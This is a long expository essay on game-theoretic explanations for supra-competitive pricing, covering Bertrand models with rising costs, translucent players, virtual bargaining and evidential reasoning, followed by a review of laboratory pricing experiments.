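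Suppose total demand is 100 − p and it costs a firm q²/2 to make q units, so that the tenth unit costs about 10 and the fiftieth about 50. If both firms charge 40, each sells 30 units and earns a profit of 1,200 − 450 = 750. A firm that undercuts slightly sells about 60 units. Its revenue doubles to about 2,400, but its cost quadruples to about 1,800, which leaves about 600. A firm that charges more than 40 sells nothing. So both firms charging 40 is a Nash equilibrium, although neither expects the other to respond to a cut.

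The same comparison gives the whole range of equilibrium prices. Suppose producing q units costs a firm kq², and each firm sells h = (100 − p)/2 units when both charge p.

- Each firm at least breaks even if ph − kh² ≥ 0, that is if p ≥ kh.
- Undercutting doesn't pay if 2ph − 4kh² ≤ ph − kh², that is if p ≤ 3kh.

The competitive price, which equals marginal cost, is 2kh and always lies between these limits. Whether the joint-profit price also lies between them depends on how steeply costs rise. In *On some aspects of price competition in a homogeneous product market*, Dastidar gives two examples, shown here with prices and quantities multiplied by ten.

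| | Cost q²/2 | Cost 3q² |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium price | 20 | 60 |
| Competitive price | 33.3 | 75 |
| Highest equilibrium price | 42.9 | 81.8 |
| Joint-profit price | 60 | 80 |

With the steeper cost, two firms charging the joint-profit price of 80 earn 500 each, and a firm that undercuts slightly earns about 400. Even in a game played once, they can therefore charge the price a cartel would choose. With two firms and a cost of kq², this is possible whenever k is at least 2.

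More competitors can make a high price easier to sustain in a game played once. According to *Bertrand competition in markets with fixed costs*, Dastidar noted this possibility in a 2001 article. In the example, five firms can sustain their joint-profit price if k is at least 1.25, because a firm that undercuts its four rivals has to serve five times as many customers as before. In the repeated game, by contrast, each additional firm makes collusion harder.

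These results depend on the assumption that a firm must serve every customer. If a firm could undercut a price of 40 and turn buyers away once an extra unit cost more than it brought in, it would sell about 40 units and earn about 800 instead of 750. Dastidar mentions regulated electricity and telephone companies, which may have to meet all demand at their posted price, and shops that give customers a voucher to buy a sold-out product later at the same price. Turning customers away may also have its own cost. The assumption suits these cases better than it suits a small manufacturer that can stop taking orders.

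The results also require each firm to charge everyone the same price. Burguet and Sákovics (2017), in *Bertrand and the long run*, let firms make a separate offer to each customer but require them to honour every offer a customer accepts. Starting from a common price of 40, a firm could offer 39 to just enough of its rival's customers to sell ten more units. It would earn 790 instead of 750, because it would gain sales without serving the whole market. Such offers remain profitable until price equals marginal cost, so the only equilibrium price is the competitive one, 33.3. This objection is strong for markets where sellers negotiate with each buyer, but weaker for shops that post prices.

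### When earlier investment makes costs rise

Many firms could double their output at the same unit cost if they had time to double everything they use. Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin (2014) point out in *Tacit Collusion in a One-Shot Game of Price Competition* that such firms can still face rising costs when they set prices, because they have already fixed some of their inputs. For example, a shop chooses its floor space first and can later change only how many staff it has. If more customers come than it planned for, the shelves empty faster, and the shop needs more and more staff per sale to keep them full.

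Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin model two firms that first choose how much of the fixed input to buy. The firms then see each other's choices, set prices once and serve every customer. The second stage works like Dastidar's game, with a range of equilibrium prices. To select one, Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin assume payoff dominance, which excludes any equilibrium if another gives both firms more profit. They conclude that the firms choose equal amounts of the fixed input and then the price that maximises their joint profit, or the nearest price that neither would undercut.

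Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin (2019) acknowledge in *A general model of price competition with soft capacity constraints* that the earlier article overlooked one kind of deviation. A firm could invest heavily in the first stage and then set a price so low that rivals that had invested less would lose money by matching it. The threat of losing the market this way can keep the equilibrium price down, especially when there are few firms.

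Their later model includes this possibility, and in its numerical examples the best equilibrium price depends heavily on the fixed input's share of cost. With prices and quantities again multiplied by ten, demand is 100 − p and the long-run unit cost is between about 18 and 20. If variable inputs such as staff make up 45 percent of that cost, the best equilibrium for five firms has a price of 60, the joint-profit price. The price falls to 55.8 if they make up 60 percent and to 35.1 if they make up 75 percent, because firms can then expand more cheaply after they have invested.

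When there are few firms, the price can rise as more enter, because a firm that tries to take the whole market has to expand further. If the long-run unit cost is constant, the price eventually reaches the joint-profit level and stays there no matter how many more firms enter.

The high price still depends on the assumption that firms choose the equilibrium that is best for them. In the first of these examples, every price from about 20 to 60 is an equilibrium. Five firms could charge 60 even if none of them feared retaliation for a price cut, but the model has no mechanism that would lead them all to expect 60 rather than 30.

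### Whether to call it tacit collusion

Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin defend the term "tacit collusion" in their title by quoting Ivaldi and colleagues, who wrote that economists speak of tacit collusion only because the outcome "may well resemble that of explicit collusion". If resemblance is enough, two firms charging 80 in Dastidar's second example are colluding, since a cartel would choose the same price. But Ivaldi and colleagues were explaining why economists use the word "collusion" for firms that have not communicated. They then analyse whether the fear of later losses deters price cuts.

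In the 2012 working paper version of the article, Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin state that retaliation does not produce their result. Their firms do anticipate one kind of reaction, because a firm that invests more can change the prices both will charge in the second stage. But once they set prices, neither firm expects the other to respond to a cut.

If prices became permanently secret, two firms that sustain 60 in the repeated game by threatening a price war would start to undercut each other. In Dastidar's example, the firms would stay at 80, because a cut would reduce a firm's profit from 500 to about 400 even if its rival never found out. An authority that wanted a lower price there couldn't get it by encouraging secret discounts to all customers, but it could let firms limit their sales. A firm that undercut 80 and served only the customers it wanted would earn about 533, so 80 would no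 longer be an equilibrium.

The best argument for calling this tacit collusion is that the firms still need a shared expectation about the price. Both prefer 80 to 75, where they would earn about 469 each, but a firm that charges 80 while the other charges 75 sells nothing. Settling on 80 without talking takes some tacit coordination, as it does in a repeated game. But firms in a repeated game also need a threat to stop each other from cutting the price, and the firms in Dastidar's example do not.

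These prices are therefore better described as supra-competitive than as collusive, as long as "supra-competitive" means above the competitive price. A price of 80 is itself a Nash price, and it is only 5 above the competitive price of 75, so firms can charge what a cartel would choose without customers paying much more than they would under competition.

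## Firms that think their intentions show or imagine an agreement

Serving the whole market would cost Dastidar's firms too much, so they don't undercut a price of 80. In the identical-goods example, a firm that cuts its price from 60 to 59 nearly doubles its profit, so it needs another reason to stay at 60. In several theories, that reason comes from how the firm thinks about its rival. The game is one-shot, and the rival cannot see the firm's price before choosing its own, but the firm believes that if it changed its plan, the rival's price would be different too.

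A conjecture is a belief of this kind without an explanation, and these theories offer one. A firm may fear that its plans will leak, work out what the firms would agree on if they could talk, or take its own decision as a sign of what a similar rival is deciding.

### Plans that may leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) starts with two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Say that suing gains a firm 1 and being sued costs it 20. A firm that takes the other's decision as given will sue, because it gains 1 whatever the other does. But each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and those discussions can leak. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a leak and expects the other firm to sue too if it learns of the plan. Suing then gains the firm 1 but costs it 2 on average, so it doesn't sue.

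Halpern and Pass use "translucent" for firms that think their intentions show. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, so one player's change of plan has no effect on what the others do. Halpern and Pass represent leaked intentions through each player's beliefs about what would happen if it changed its mind. They do not model leaks as extra moves, because a response to a leak could itself leak, and so on without end.

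A translucent firm's beliefs about its rivals depend on what it intended as well as on what it does. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, build this into the definition of a best response. Let μ(s, s′) stand for what a firm believes about its rivals' prices if it intended to charge s but actually charges s′. The price s is a best response if, for every other price s′,

expected profit from s under μ(s, s) ≥ expected profit from s′ under μ(s, s′).

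Under the ordinary definition, the two beliefs are the same, so a firm that changes its mind expects its rivals to charge what they would have charged anyway.

### How likely detection has to be

Capraro and Halpern apply this definition to a Bertrand game with N firms and no costs. The cheapest firm makes a single sale and earns its price, and firms that tie for cheapest share the sale equally. Prices are whole numbers from a floor L to H, the most that buyers will pay. A firm that intends to charge H believes two things about its rivals:

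- If it changes its plan, each rival has a probability α of detecting this, independently of the others. A rival that detects it charges L.
- Otherwise, each rival charges H with probability β and L with probability 1 − β.

After a change of plan, a given rival therefore still charges H with probability γ = (1 − α)β. Charging H is a best response if and only if

β^(N−1) ≥ max{γ^(N−1)·N(H − 1)/H, f·L·N/H}.

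Multiplying both sides of the condition by H/N makes it easier to read. The left side becomes the firm's expected profit at H, since it sells only if every rival also charges H and then gets an equal share. The first term in the braces becomes its expected profit from undercutting slightly, at H − 1. The second becomes its expected profit at the floor, where its expected share of the sale is f = (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1))/N. Capraro and Halpern show that no other deviation is more profitable than both of these.

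With two firms and prices from 2 to 100, a firm that charges 100 earns 50 if its rival does the same, so it expects 50β. If it charges 99, it expects 99(1 − α)β. The β cancels, so the cut isn't profitable if 50 ≥ 99(1 − α), or α is at least about 0.495. If the firm drops to 2, it earns 2 when the rival is still at 100 and 1 when the rival is also at 2, so it expects 1 + γ. That is no better than 50β if β is at least about 0.02. A firm that thinks its intentions show about half the time will therefore charge 100 even if it has very little faith in its rival.

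With four firms, charging 100 brings 25β³ and charging 99 brings 99(1 − α)³β³, so α only needs to be about 0.368. But β must now be at least 0.29.

| Firms | Smallest α that deters a cut to 99 | Chance that at least one rival detects it | Smallest β, at that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.747 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.899 | 0.71 |

The required α falls as the number of firms grows because more rivals might notice a firm's change of plan, and a single rival charging 2 is enough to take the sale. The required chance that at least one rival notices still rises with the number of firms, staying just below 1 − 1/N, the chance of a timely response that deters a cut when rivals can answer before customers buy. If all the rivals learned of the cut from the same leak, their detections would not be independent, and α itself would have to be about 0.75 with four firms.

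The required β rises because a firm charging 100 sells nothing unless every rival charges 100 too. With four firms and a β of 0.2, that happens less than 1 percent of the time, so the firm expects to earn 0.20 by charging 100, compared with about 0.57 by charging the floor. A higher floor also makes charging the floor more attractive. If the floor rises from 2 to 20 with two firms, the required β rises from 0.02 to about 0.22, while the required α stays the same.

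*Translucent Players* (2014), a longer early version of the article, omits the requirement on α because its proof assumes that a slight price cut never raises a firm's profit. But a firm that thinks it is opaque and is sure its rival will charge 100 can raise its profit from 50 to 99 by cutting its price slightly.

The results also depend on how the firm expects a rival to respond to a cut it detects. If the rival would only match a price of 99, the firm still gets 49.50, and α has to be about 0.99 to deter the cut. However, a rival that knows about the 99 does best to charge 98, which leaves the firm with no sales, just as a price of 2 would.

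But a rival that can detect a plan to charge 99 can presumably also detect a plan to charge 100 and undercut it. In the model, rivals respond to a change of plan but never to a plan that stays the same. Capraro and Halpern point out that their condition concerns only what the firm believes, not what the rival would actually do. This leaves open whether a firm could ever be right to believe that its rivals respond this way.

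The theory also does not single out the price of 100. In what *Translucent Players* calls a translucent equilibrium, firms are right about what the others charge, but they may hold any belief about what would happen if they changed their own price. Two firms that both charge 40 can each believe that any change would lead the other to charge 2, so neither changes its price. The same belief can support any common price from 2 to 100. According to Halpern and Pass, beliefs of this kind can justify any choice except one whose best possible result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. With two firms, no price guarantees more than 1 and every price could bring more than 1, so this exception rules out no price.

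### Rivals who learn of a cut but not of a high price

*Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2013) describes a game in which such a belief would be correct, adapted from Nishihara's work on the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects and offer each a shorter sentence for confessing. The suspects share a lawyer who attends both negotiations. They instruct him to advise each of them to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, in which case he must advise confessing too. He must tell them nothing else.

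A suspect who hears the advice to stay silent doesn't know whether he is the first or the second to decide. If he is first and confesses, the other suspect will find out and confess as well. If he is second, it is too late for the other to respond. With an even chance of each, staying silent is best if he would gain no more by confessing alone than he would lose if both confessed instead of neither.

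The same arrangement can work for prices. Suppose a go-between visits two firms in random order, and each must set its price during the visit. The go-between recommends 60 unless the other firm has already set a different price, in which case it recommends 20. A firm that cuts to 59 earns nothing if it was visited first and 1,599 if it was visited second. That averages 799.50, slightly less than the 800 it would earn by charging 60, so it follows the advice. The same holds with more firms. If n firms are visited in random order, only the last can undercut safely, so a firm earns 1,599/n on average by cutting and 1,600/n by charging 60.

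The firms in this game sign no contracts and can ignore the go-between's advice. The threat may still be credible, because the go-between needn't reveal how far the first firm has cut its price. In the differentiated-goods example, a firm that cuts from 6 to 4.5 would earn about 32.1 if its rival knew the new price, since the rival's best reply is 4.125. But the go-between could recommend a price of 3 without revealing the cut. That is the rival's best reply if it believes the first firm is charging zero, and it has no evidence to the contrary. If the rival follows the recommendation, the first firm earns only 27.

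Salcedo uses the term "interdependent-choice equilibria" for the outcomes that such a go-between can achieve. He proves that firms that meet only once, without binding commitments or side payments, cannot achieve any others, however they arrange the order of moves and who learns what. If a player could always respond to a deviation, the set of outcomes would be the same as when players' conjectures need not be correct. The set is smaller because it is uncertain who moves last.

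A person who visits competitors and tells them what to charge is running a cartel, so this mechanism is not tacit. Salcedo also offers the result as a prediction for cases where an outsider doesn't know the order of moves or what each firm can see. Two firms might be in the right situation without having arranged it, but that situation is peculiar because a firm must learn of a rival's price cut and must not learn that the rival has kept its price high. For example, a petrol station that sees a price of 60 across the street knows that it is moving second and can safely charge 59.

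### An agreement that nobody makes

Firms that can't observe each other may still be able to guess what they would agree on. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2017), in *Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition*, call this virtual bargaining. Each firm imagines the negotiation and then does its part of the result, without any communication. Because nobody can enforce the imagined agreement, the firm looks for one that would not leave it too badly off if the other broke it. The method has three steps:

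1. For each possible pair of prices, a firm works out its worst payoff. This is the lower of its profit if the rival keeps to the agreement and its profit if the rival instead makes its best response to the firm's agreed price.
2. The firms keep only the feasible agreements, in which neither can raise its own worst payoff by changing its own price.
3. They choose the feasible agreement that maximises the product of their gains in worst payoff over the least each would get from any feasible agreement. (This is a standard formula for the outcome of bargaining, which John Nash proposed.)

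In the differentiated-goods example, a rival that best-responds to a price of p charges 3 + p/4. A firm that has agreed to charge p then earns

p(12 − 2p + 3 + p/4) = p(15 − 1.75p),

which is highest at a price of 15/3.5, or about 4.29. In general form, the rival charges (a + d·p)/(2b), and the firm's profit peaks at

p = a(2b + d)/(2(2b² − d²)).

An agreement to charge 4.29 each is feasible. Each firm earns 33.06 if its rival keeps to the agreement and 32.14 if its rival best-responds by charging 4.07, and no other price would give the firm a higher worst-case payoff. The joint-profit price of 6 is not feasible, because a firm charging it would earn only 27 if its rival undercut it by charging 4.5. The firm would do better to offer 4.29. The only other feasible agreement is the Nash price of 4, where each firm earns 32. Both firms prefer 4.29, so that is the virtual bargain.

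A price leader, a firm that must set its price first and let its rival respond, would also choose 4.29 because it has the same profit formula. Its rival would then charge 4.07, whereas under virtual bargaining both firms charge 4.29.

The increase is only a seventh of the way from 4 to 6. How far prices can rise depends on how much a firm suffers when the other breaks the agreement. Melkonyan and colleagues illustrate this with the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which two players each name a sum between $1 and $100. Both receive the lower sum, and the player who named the higher one pays the other $2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $1. But a player who sticks to an agreement on $100 still gets $97 if the other breaks it by naming $99, the best response. Virtual bargainers therefore agree on $100.

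At the other extreme, when goods are identical, the rival's best response to a price of 60 leaves the firm with no customers, and the same is true of almost every lower price. If prices are whole numbers, the virtual bargain is 21, which is already a Nash equilibrium price. The method therefore does little to explain higher prices in the market where the Bertrand paradox is sharpest.

### Why imagined agreements raise prices but don't restrict output

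Virtual bargaining has no effect when firms choose quantities, as in Cournot's model. If the two firms in the identical-goods example choose outputs, each makes about 26.7 units and earns about 711 in the Nash equilibrium. They would earn 800 each if both made 20. But if one keeps to 20, the other's best response is to make 30, which lowers the price to 50 and leaves the first firm with 600. The first firm could raise its worst payoff to 800 by making 40 units, because its rival's best response to 40 is 20. An agreement to restrict output is therefore not feasible, and the firms end up at the Nash outcome.

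When a firm raises its price, its rival's best response is to raise its own price somewhat, which reduces the firm's loss if the rival breaks the agreement. The loss is worse when a firm restricts its output, because the rival's best response is then to produce more. Melkonyan and colleagues use this difference to explain why researchers find more collusion when firms compete in prices than in quantities.

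A sceptic can object that the firms are not maximising profit. If the rival keeps to the agreement and charges 4.29, a firm would earn slightly more at 4.05 than at 4.29. If the rival breaks the agreement and charges 4.07, the firm would again earn more at 4.05. The firm considers only these two cases, so the sceptic would expect it to charge 4.05.

Melkonyan and colleagues answer that a firm considering another price is comparing agreements rather than planning a secret cut. If the firms agreed on a lower price, a disloyal rival would charge less too. They admit that this makes the firm's beliefs somewhat inconsistent, since it is unsure whether its rival will keep the agreement but certain that it will do so itself. They compare this to real bargaining, where people know their own intentions better than the other side's, and cite experiments in which people disliked breaking even unspoken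 social rules.

This may describe how some people behave. The temptation to cut is also only about 0.09 at a price of 4.29, compared with 4.5 at the joint-profit price, so even a mild dislike of breaking a bargain could be enough to prevent a cut. But no expected response deters a secret cut to 4.05, and the resulting price is better described as supra-competitive than as tacitly collusive.

### A firm's own choice as evidence

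A manager may also treat his own decision as a guide to what a similar rival is deciding, and so compare only outcomes where both charge the same price. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. Superrational players of a symmetric game choose whatever is best if everyone chooses it. In the pricing examples, those choices are 60 and 6.

Later models allow a weaker link between a player's choice and what it expects others to do. Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami give each player a function from its own choice to a belief about the others' choices. In their evidential equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given that function. If the belief is correct and doesn't depend on the player's own choice, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski's model of magical thinking covers symmetric games with two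 players and two choices. Each player acts as if there were some chance that the other's choice would mirror its own.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a probability s that its rival's price will mirror its own, and otherwise expects the rival to keep to the usual price. Then s has the same effect on prices as m, the probability that a rival matches a cut before customers buy. Prices rise gradually with s when the goods differ, but with identical goods even a slight doubt that the rival will mirror a cut makes a tiny one worthwhile.

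The belief is much more effective when firms choose between a few prices that are far apart. In Salop's example, two sellers earn 100 each if both charge the high price and 70 each if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 140 and the other loses 10. A seller who otherwise expects its rival to charge the high price will charge it too if s is at least 4/7. Results from games with two choices may therefore exaggerate how much reasoning from similarity helps firms that can cut their prices by a penny. The reasoning also becomes vaguer when firms differ, since a firm with a cost of 20 and one with a cost of 30 could think alike and still charge different prices.

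Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. According to Capraro and Halpern, 90 percent of participants defected, or chose selfishly, when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63 percent did so when they didn't know. A player who already knows the other's choice can't treat his own as evidence about it. Shafir and Tversky used the term quasi-magical thinking for people acting as if their own reasoning influenced the other player's while knowing that it doesn't. But Capraro and Halpern claim that translucency can also explain the result, since a player who already knows the other's choice doesn't have to fear that the other will detect his intention to defect and respond to it.

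### Evidence is not influence

The main objection to reasoning from similarity is that it treats evidence about a rival's price as influence over that price. Suppose that managers in Salop's example make the same choice as their rivals 90 percent of the time because they trained at the same company. Those who charge the high price earn 89 on average, and those who charge the low price earn 77. But every manager who charged the high price would have earned more by charging the low one, because the rival's price would have been the same. The manager would have earned 140 instead of 100 against a rival at the high price, and 70 instead of losing 10 against a rival at the low price.

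Philosophers disagree about which comparison should guide a choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, define equilibrium in a way that separates evidence from influence. The players' choices have no causal effect on each other, as in standard game theory, but a player's beliefs about the other's choice may still vary with the player's own choice. In the example, the managers' shared training makes one manager's price good evidence of the other's.

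So the belief can be true, but it is doubtful whether a firm should act on it. For a firm that wants as much profit as possible, the causal argument seems stronger. The shared training affects a manager's price through his inclinations and habits of thought. Once he notices that he is inclined to charge the high price, he has already learned all he can about the rival from their shared training, and actually charging that price gives him no further evidence. He can then charge the low price and expect to earn more. Someone who accepts evidential reasoning could answer that the rival will notice the same opportunity, so both will end up with 70. That is correct, and Nash equilibrium predicts the same outcome.

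### Beliefs that are false but useful

Translucency faces a different objection because it claims that a firm's change of plan leads its rival to act differently. If plans leak before the rival has set its price, the game has a second move, and α is the probability of a timely response. The theory then gives a new reason why a rival might respond in time. If plans don't leak, the firm is making a mistake that costs it nearly half of what it could earn.

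Capraro and Halpern accept that the belief is "arguably inappropriate" when strangers play anonymously over computers, but they reply that people bring it from everyday life, where a guilty face or a careless remark often does reveal a change of plan. They cite Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, who found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. They also cite studies in which people gave more to a common fund after seeing a picture of watching eyes, perhaps because it made them feel more transparent. They assume that people initially intend to cooperate, and support this with experiments in which participants under time pressure cooperated more than those who had to wait.

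This makes translucency a reasonable hypothesis about individuals, but Capraro and Halpern note that a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which players care about total welfare and the worst-off player, accounts for the same patterns in the games they study. They also say that nobody has yet measured whether people believe they are translucent, or how high their α is.

The hypothesis is less convincing for companies. A false belief that rivals can detect a firm's intentions can last as long as nobody tests it, but a retailer with hundreds of products can test it cheaply by cutting the price of one without warning and checking whether its rival's price changed at the same moment.

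## What people do in pricing experiments

Economists use laboratory experiments to test theories about how expected responses to a price cut affect pricing. Participants act as sellers and earn real money. The researcher controls whether the same sellers meet again, what they see and how fast they can respond, and can therefore remove one reason to expect a response while keeping others.

### Sellers who meet as strangers

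The game that Capraro and Halpern analysed comes from an experiment that Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy published in 2000. Each seller chooses a price from 2 to 100, and the seller with the lowest price earns that price. Participants played ten rounds against randomly drawn opponents, so no one could count on a particular rival to punish a low price later. With three or four sellers, the winning price came close to the Nash price of 2 once participants had some experience, but with two sellers it stayed well above 2.

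The result for two sellers counts against the Nash prediction and is hard to explain by fear of retaliation from the same rival. Translucency can explain it, because a seller needs less faith in one rival than in three. But *Translucent Players* lists the effect of the number of sellers among the known regularities that the theory is meant to explain, so the fit is only weak evidence for the theory.

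Error may also explain the result. If both sellers charge 2, each earns 1, so a seller who tries 50 instead gives up only 1. A higher price floor would increase this loss. If the lowest permitted price were 20, each seller would earn 10 at the floor and lose all of it by charging more.

Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2002) varied the price floor and found that raising it lowered the joint profits of two sellers, although in theory a higher floor raises profits by ruling out the lowest prices. This reversal did not occur with four sellers. A model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, accounted for the high prices under a low floor but not for the full effect of raising it. Dufwenberg and colleagues found statistical support for a further explanation based on how "threatening" an equilibrium is. Translucency also predicts the direction of the effect, because a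 higher floor makes the safe choice more attractive.

The high prices in pairs also depended on what participants could see. *Group dynamics in experimental studies* returned to the two-seller game and found that prices became competitive when participants saw only their own opponents' choices. With full information, prices did not settle at the Nash level but cycled up and down over 25 rounds. The paper attributes this to a mixture of learning and leadership by example. Someone who charges a high price may lose the round but encourage others in the room, some of whom will be opponents later. The games were therefore less isolated than random matching suggests. This finding fits poorly with translucency, since a person's feeling that a rival can read his intentions shouldn't depend much on whether he sees other pairs' prices.

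### More sellers, and more time to learn

When the same sellers meet repeatedly, they can retaliate. In 2004, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler compared markets with two to five sellers who chose quantities. Pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three usually ended near the Nash outcome, and larger groups were often more competitive than that. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a later experiment and a meta-analysis by Horstmann and colleagues also found the most tacit collusion in pairs, as did several price experiments.

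The theory of repeated games predicts that collusion is harder with more sellers, because a seller with more rivals gains more by undercutting them. The number of sellers could also matter because cooperating is riskier in a larger group, even if the gain from cheating is the same. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to start by cooperating, the chance that all rivals do so is 90 percent for a seller with one rival, but only 43 percent for a seller with eight.

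Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, separated the two effects. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, and could change their choices at any moment until the game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, and a lone defector earned 18 or 22, depending on the version. These payoffs were the same for every group size, so the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation was too, yet cooperation still fell as groups grew. Martinez-Martinez and Normann attribute this to cooperation being riskier in larger groups when players are unsure what the others will do. Group size had a weaker effect when the payoffs discouraged cooperation in groups of every size.

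In other sessions, participants could choose any level of cooperation between the two extremes. Cooperation fell sharply, even though the intermediate choices should have helped if people build trust in small steps, as Harrington's firms do when they raise prices gradually. Results from games with two choices may therefore not apply to sellers who can choose among many prices.

Experience can also make people more collusive. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had groups of two and three choose quantities for 1,200 rounds. Play was very competitive at first, when people copied whoever had earned the most, but later became more collusive. Participants had learned that rivals quickly matched any departure from cooperation and also matched a return to it. This is fairly direct evidence that people can come to expect a response because they have experienced one. In a replication, however, pairs again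 learned to collude but no group of four became permanently collusive.

### Prices compared with quantities

The simplest repeated-game calculation does poorly when researchers compare price and quantity markets. Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, reviewed four sets of experiments that included both: those of Fouraker and Siegel (1963), Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), Davis (2002), and Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia (2006). For each market they calculated

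(joint-profit earnings − Nash earnings) / (earnings from a one-round deviation − joint-profit earnings).

A higher number means that trigger strategies can sustain collusion among less patient sellers. An index of 1 corresponds to a required δ of 0.5, and an index of 0.44 to one of about 0.70. They then measured actual collusion on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 the joint-profit price. These are the results when sellers had detailed information about their rivals:

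| Experiment | Sellers | Index, quantities | Index, prices | Collusion, quantities | Collusion, prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel | 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| Fouraker and Siegel | 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Huck and colleagues | 4 | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Davis | 4 | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Altavilla and colleagues, identical goods in the quantity market | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.86 | 0.08 |

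In every row, the index predicts at least as much collusion when sellers set quantities as when they set prices, but measured collusion was higher with prices. The article's title slightly overstates how much the price-setters colluded. With four sellers, they charged almost exactly the Nash price, and the difference arose because the quantity-setters produced more than the Nash amount.

Imitation may explain much of that difference. Sellers of the same good all receive the same price, so as long as it exceeds cost, whoever produces most also earns most. Anyone who copies the most successful seller produces more, and the price falls. This explanation is weaker when sellers can't see each other's profits, and in most of the experiments the difference remained without that information. Errors could also contribute, since the Nash choice was usually near the bottom of the permitted range and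 a random choice would tend to be a high price or a high quantity. Suetens and Potters doubt that errors fully explain the difference, because it was largest in the later rounds, after participants had had time to learn.

Virtual bargaining predicts higher prices but no change in quantities, so it gets the direction right. The experiment by Altavilla and colleagues allows a closer test. Its price market is the differentiated-goods example with every price and quantity doubled, so the Nash price is 8, the joint-profit price is 12 and the virtual bargain is about 8.57. Sellers with a fixed partner and detailed information charged about 8.3 on average. Sellers who changed partners and knew less about their rivals charged about 11. Virtual bargaining doesn't explain a price that high, and neither does the threat of punishment, which should matter more with a fixed partner. The two groups differed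 in both matching and information, so we can't tell from this comparison which raised the price.

### When rivals can respond at once

The effect of response speed is easier to isolate. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, then gave everyone a new partner. In some sessions, participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time and immediately saw when their partner switched. In others, they could respond only at the end of each of eight equal steps, or not at all. Each player earned at a rate of 10 while both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. The table gives the median share of time that both players cooperated, after they had practised.

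| Rate for defecting alone / rate if both defect | Continuous | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Concern for others alone can't explain this pattern, because the payoffs were the same in every column and almost nobody managed to cooperate in the last one. The standard theory of repeated games also predicts the behavior poorly. Everyone knew when the minute would end, so by backward reasoning nobody should have cooperated, but most pairs cooperated within a few seconds and stopped only just before the end.

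Friedman and Oprea explain this by supposing that people don't mind missing a very small gain. Take the game with rates of 18 and 4, and a player who cooperates until the other defects and then follows after a delay of τ, measured as a fraction of the minute. During the delay this player earns 0 instead of 4. By not defecting first, the player also missed the chance to earn 18 instead of 10 for an equally long time. The total loss compared with perfect timing is

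4τ + (18 − 10)τ = 12τ.

The median reaction took 0.62 seconds, or about 1 percent of the minute, so the loss was about 0.12 points when full cooperation would earn 10. With eight steps, the loss is 1.5 points. Under some further assumptions, the model predicts that both players cooperate for 1 − 4.24τ of the time, where τ is the reaction delay as a fraction of the minute. This prediction was tested in new sessions with between two and 60 steps. Players never sustained cooperation with two or four steps. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the delay shrank, and with 60 steps it was close to the level in continuous time.

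The responses that supported cooperation were quick and forgiving. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the defector was the first to return to cooperation in 82 percent of cases, and the other player offered to cooperate first in another 16 percent. Few pairs seemed to use trigger strategies. But with only two choices, matching a defection and punishing it are the same act, so the experiment can't show whether a seller would answer a small price cut with an equal cut or a price war.

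*Price Setting Rules and Competition* (Tam, 2023) first studied price setting in groups of three sellers who could change their prices either once or four times per period. More frequent changes lowered the average price. When players were relatively patient, it fell from 2.26 to 1.86, compared with a Nash price of 2. The price was lowest where repeated-game incentives to collude were strongest. Sellers used the extra opportunities to undercut one another, then raised their prices again at the start of the next period.

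Tam then had pairs compete for an hour, with demand switching between high and low every 20 seconds. When demand was high, the joint-profit price was 17 and the Nash price 3 or 4. Pairs who could change prices at any time charged significantly more than pairs whose prices could change only every 20 seconds, and more of them colluded fully. This looks like the effect Friedman and Oprea found. However, shortening the interval from 20 seconds to 2.5, which cut the time a seller could profit from an unanswered price cut to an eighth, left prices virtually unchanged.

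If the gain from a cut determined prices, they should have moved towards the level in the unrestricted market. Even 20 seconds is only about half a percent of an hour, a smaller share of the game than one reaction in the 60-second experiment. Tam suggests that sellers who can act at any time tend to leave a good arrangement alone, while a fixed time for setting prices prompts them to reconsider and start a price war.

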